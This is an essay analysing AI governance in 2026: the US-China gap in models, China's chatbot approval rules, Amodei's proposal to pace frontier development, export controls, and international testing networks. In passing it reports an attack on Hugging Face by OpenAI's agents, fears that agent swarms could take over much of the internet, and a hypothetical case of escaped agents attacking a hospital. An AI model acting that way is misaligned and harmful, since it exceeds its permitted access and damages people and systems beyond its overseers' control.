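Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A one-month delay would not have closed even the smallest gap, so leads of only weeks may be more typical between American companies than between countries.

The American lead over China is smaller on other measures. Stanford's 2025 AI Index used votes from people who compared two anonymous answers and chose the better one. The top American model's advantage over the top Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These votes may understate the lead, because many users may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in a cyberattack or a mathematical proof.

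In May 2026 Anthropic said that the United States and other democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, but that the contest in model intelligence was closer. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently. Bauschard also questions what the lead is in, since the United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, and a better model does not supply the minerals, factories and engineers needed to make drones.

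These estimates may also not hold for late 2026. They compare released models, but the leading American developers have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer because AI is helping to build its successors. If American developers benefit more from this than Chinese ones, the gap could widen. A month's delay would then also mean losing more progress than it did in 2024.

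### Are Chinese developers unregulated?

China regulates public AI products more tightly than the United States does. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which publishes part of each filing in a registry. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. The process for offering a chatbot to the Chinese public is closer to licensing than any American law. A company generally has to file its algorithm, pass a security assessment and wait for the regulator's approval.

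The assessment mostly covers the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political or commercial. It also calls for a separate list of questions that the model should not answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

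China's generative AI rules do not apply to research or to models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore keep working on its next model while it waits for approval, as in the less burdensome kind of review described above. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had approved 346 generative AI services.

Guthrie's premise is only partly right. China restricted its own developers without waiting for the United States, and those developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having to seek approval. Nobody knows how much closer they would be without that requirement. But China's restrictions serve political control more than protection against catastrophe, and they do little to slow the kind of research that worries Amodei.

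### Slowing down by the size of the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous but concludes that American developers should slow down because of the recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

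The plan's first step is to embed evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic has begun to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments, if anyone can verify that they keep it.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Bauschard explains that, in Amodei's view, the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party without falling behind. If they lead by seven months, they can slow down by seven months on their own. To gain the full year or two, they would need a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down as well.

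Amodei wants both cooperation with China and a larger American lead in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that he expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. The article quotes the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, who finds it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

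Export controls can coexist with an agreement to slow AI development. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. But export controls give China less reason to accept a deal, since a joint slowdown could preserve an American lead that the controls had widened. Bauschard adds a more serious danger, that Chinese leaders who expected the lead to become permanent might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before it did.

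Slowing down may use up less of the American lead than Amodei's rule suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If Chinese developers lost half a month for every month that American developers gave up, a six-month lead would allow a 12-month slowdown. The actual fraction is unknown, and it would shrink if Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

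Commercial interest could explain part of each company's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, although a slowdown might be less useful to companies that are behind. Meta would gain from a rule that never delayed a release. These motives are a reason for outside verification, but they don't show whether a slowdown is wise.

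In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree, and have announced a bill to temporarily pause the most advanced development. At the conference White covered, Casar said that AI is not an arms race anyone can win.

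### Do rules drive developers abroad?

Advocates of light rules often say that strict ones drive developers away. In *How — and who — should govern AI?*, Polyakova, who leads the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the EU's focus on risk has held back European developers and discouraged American companies from offering their technology in Europe, but gives no figures. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, has also blamed red tape for Europe's slow progress, according to The Stack.

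The fall in European technology investment after the GDPR gives some support to the view that regulation drives companies abroad, but losing investment is different from a company moving. Environmental rules offer more direct evidence on relocation. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict rules affect where polluting industries operate, but much less than factors such as transport costs and the quality of local workers.

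Moving would also achieve little under the EU's AI Act, which applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that left Paris for Texas would still have to comply or give up its European customers. Rather than comply with the GDPR when it took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and many other American news sites blocked European readers, who brought them little revenue.

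OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. A developer with large European sales usually gains more by complying than by leaving.

### Do rules spread abroad?

A company may follow one market's rule everywhere if that is easier than making two products. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because separate phones for Europe would have been awkward to make. When EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in Europe, because software is easy to vary by country.

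The EU's AI rules could change products worldwide or only in Europe. If a test required by the EU leads a developer to retrain its model, customers everywhere probably get the safer version. If the developer only adds a filter, it can switch the filter off outside Europe. It can also release the model elsewhere first, as several companies have done with AI products.

The effect of competition also depends on how much pressure a government can resist. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A small country is more vulnerable to tariffs and has less to offer a developer, which is a reason for countries to act together.

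### The Finland-Norway call and the network alternative

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a joint appeal that Finland and Norway led in September. The first signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. None came from the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, or from the United Kingdom, which runs AISI. By Komaitis's count, more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. Orpo was among the first signatories, which is consistent with wanting less red tape if the testing covers only a few powerful models.

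The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They do not specify who would make the testing mandatory, so for now that depends on each country's laws.

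Komaitis considers the testing essential but prefers a network of national testing institutes to a central institution. Each institute could study what others might miss. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, might find a risk in a language that evaluators in Silicon Valley don't speak. For the network to be useful, the institutes would need common standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation and controlled access to models.

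Part of such a network has existed since November 2024, when governments launched an international network of institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU but not China. Members have run joint tests of AI agents in several languages.

A network of national institutes and a central institution differ most once someone finds a danger. If the institute in London discovered that a new model could disable power grids, it could send its method through the network to Singapore and Nairobi, and both could repeat the test within days. No institute could stop the model unless its own country's law allowed it to. A central institution could call governments together, but it could stop the model only if they had given it that power. The proposed institution would therefore add most where the United States and China had agreed to be bound, whereas a network can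 begin without them.

A network still depends on the countries where the developers are. In June, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such an order could leave a foreign institute with no models to test. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might restore some access.

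### What works without agreement between rivals?

A government doesn't need other governments' agreement to require testing before a model is sold in its market. Such a rule would cover Chinese and American developers alike, but not models that developers use only internally. Testing institutes can also examine a rival country's open-weight models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

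| Measure | Who has to agree | What it can do without a US-China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing as a condition of sale | The government of that market | Cover every developer that sells there |
| Embedded assessors | The developer, unless its government requires them | Check that country's developers |
| Linked testing institutes | The institutes, and developers for unreleased models | Share methods and warnings |
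| Export controls on chips | The countries that make chips and equipment | Slow a rival, but make a later agreement harder |
| Slower development | The leading country's developers or government | Gain about as much time as the lead allows |
| US-China incident hotline | Both governments | Nothing |

The US-China hotline, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September, as Amodei notes in his November essay, shows that rivals can agree on narrow measures. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of the US government. Both governments benefit, and neither has to slow its own research. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments and leading AI companies also pledged in Paris on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents and to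 test powerful models for dangerous capabilities.

The Toda Peace Institute objects to Amodei's plan on the grounds that an agreement among democracies can't remove a danger that crosses borders, and that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle to verify compliance or gain legitimacy. Better testing in 30 countries would still reduce the risk from the models sold there, but it would not protect those countries from a model that a developer trained in secret elsewhere.

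A joint slowdown is the hardest measure for countries to agree on. In a letter, AI workers urged the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, but the Center for American Progress points out that they did not define how. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, josefely (2026) describes why a slowdown by one side fails and distinguishes checks that one country can make alone from those that need both.

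Anthropic has suggested a treaty to slow self-improving AI, modelled on the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. Under SALT, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. Inspectors would need access to the building or to records from the chips, and each government would worry about what else the inspectors might learn.
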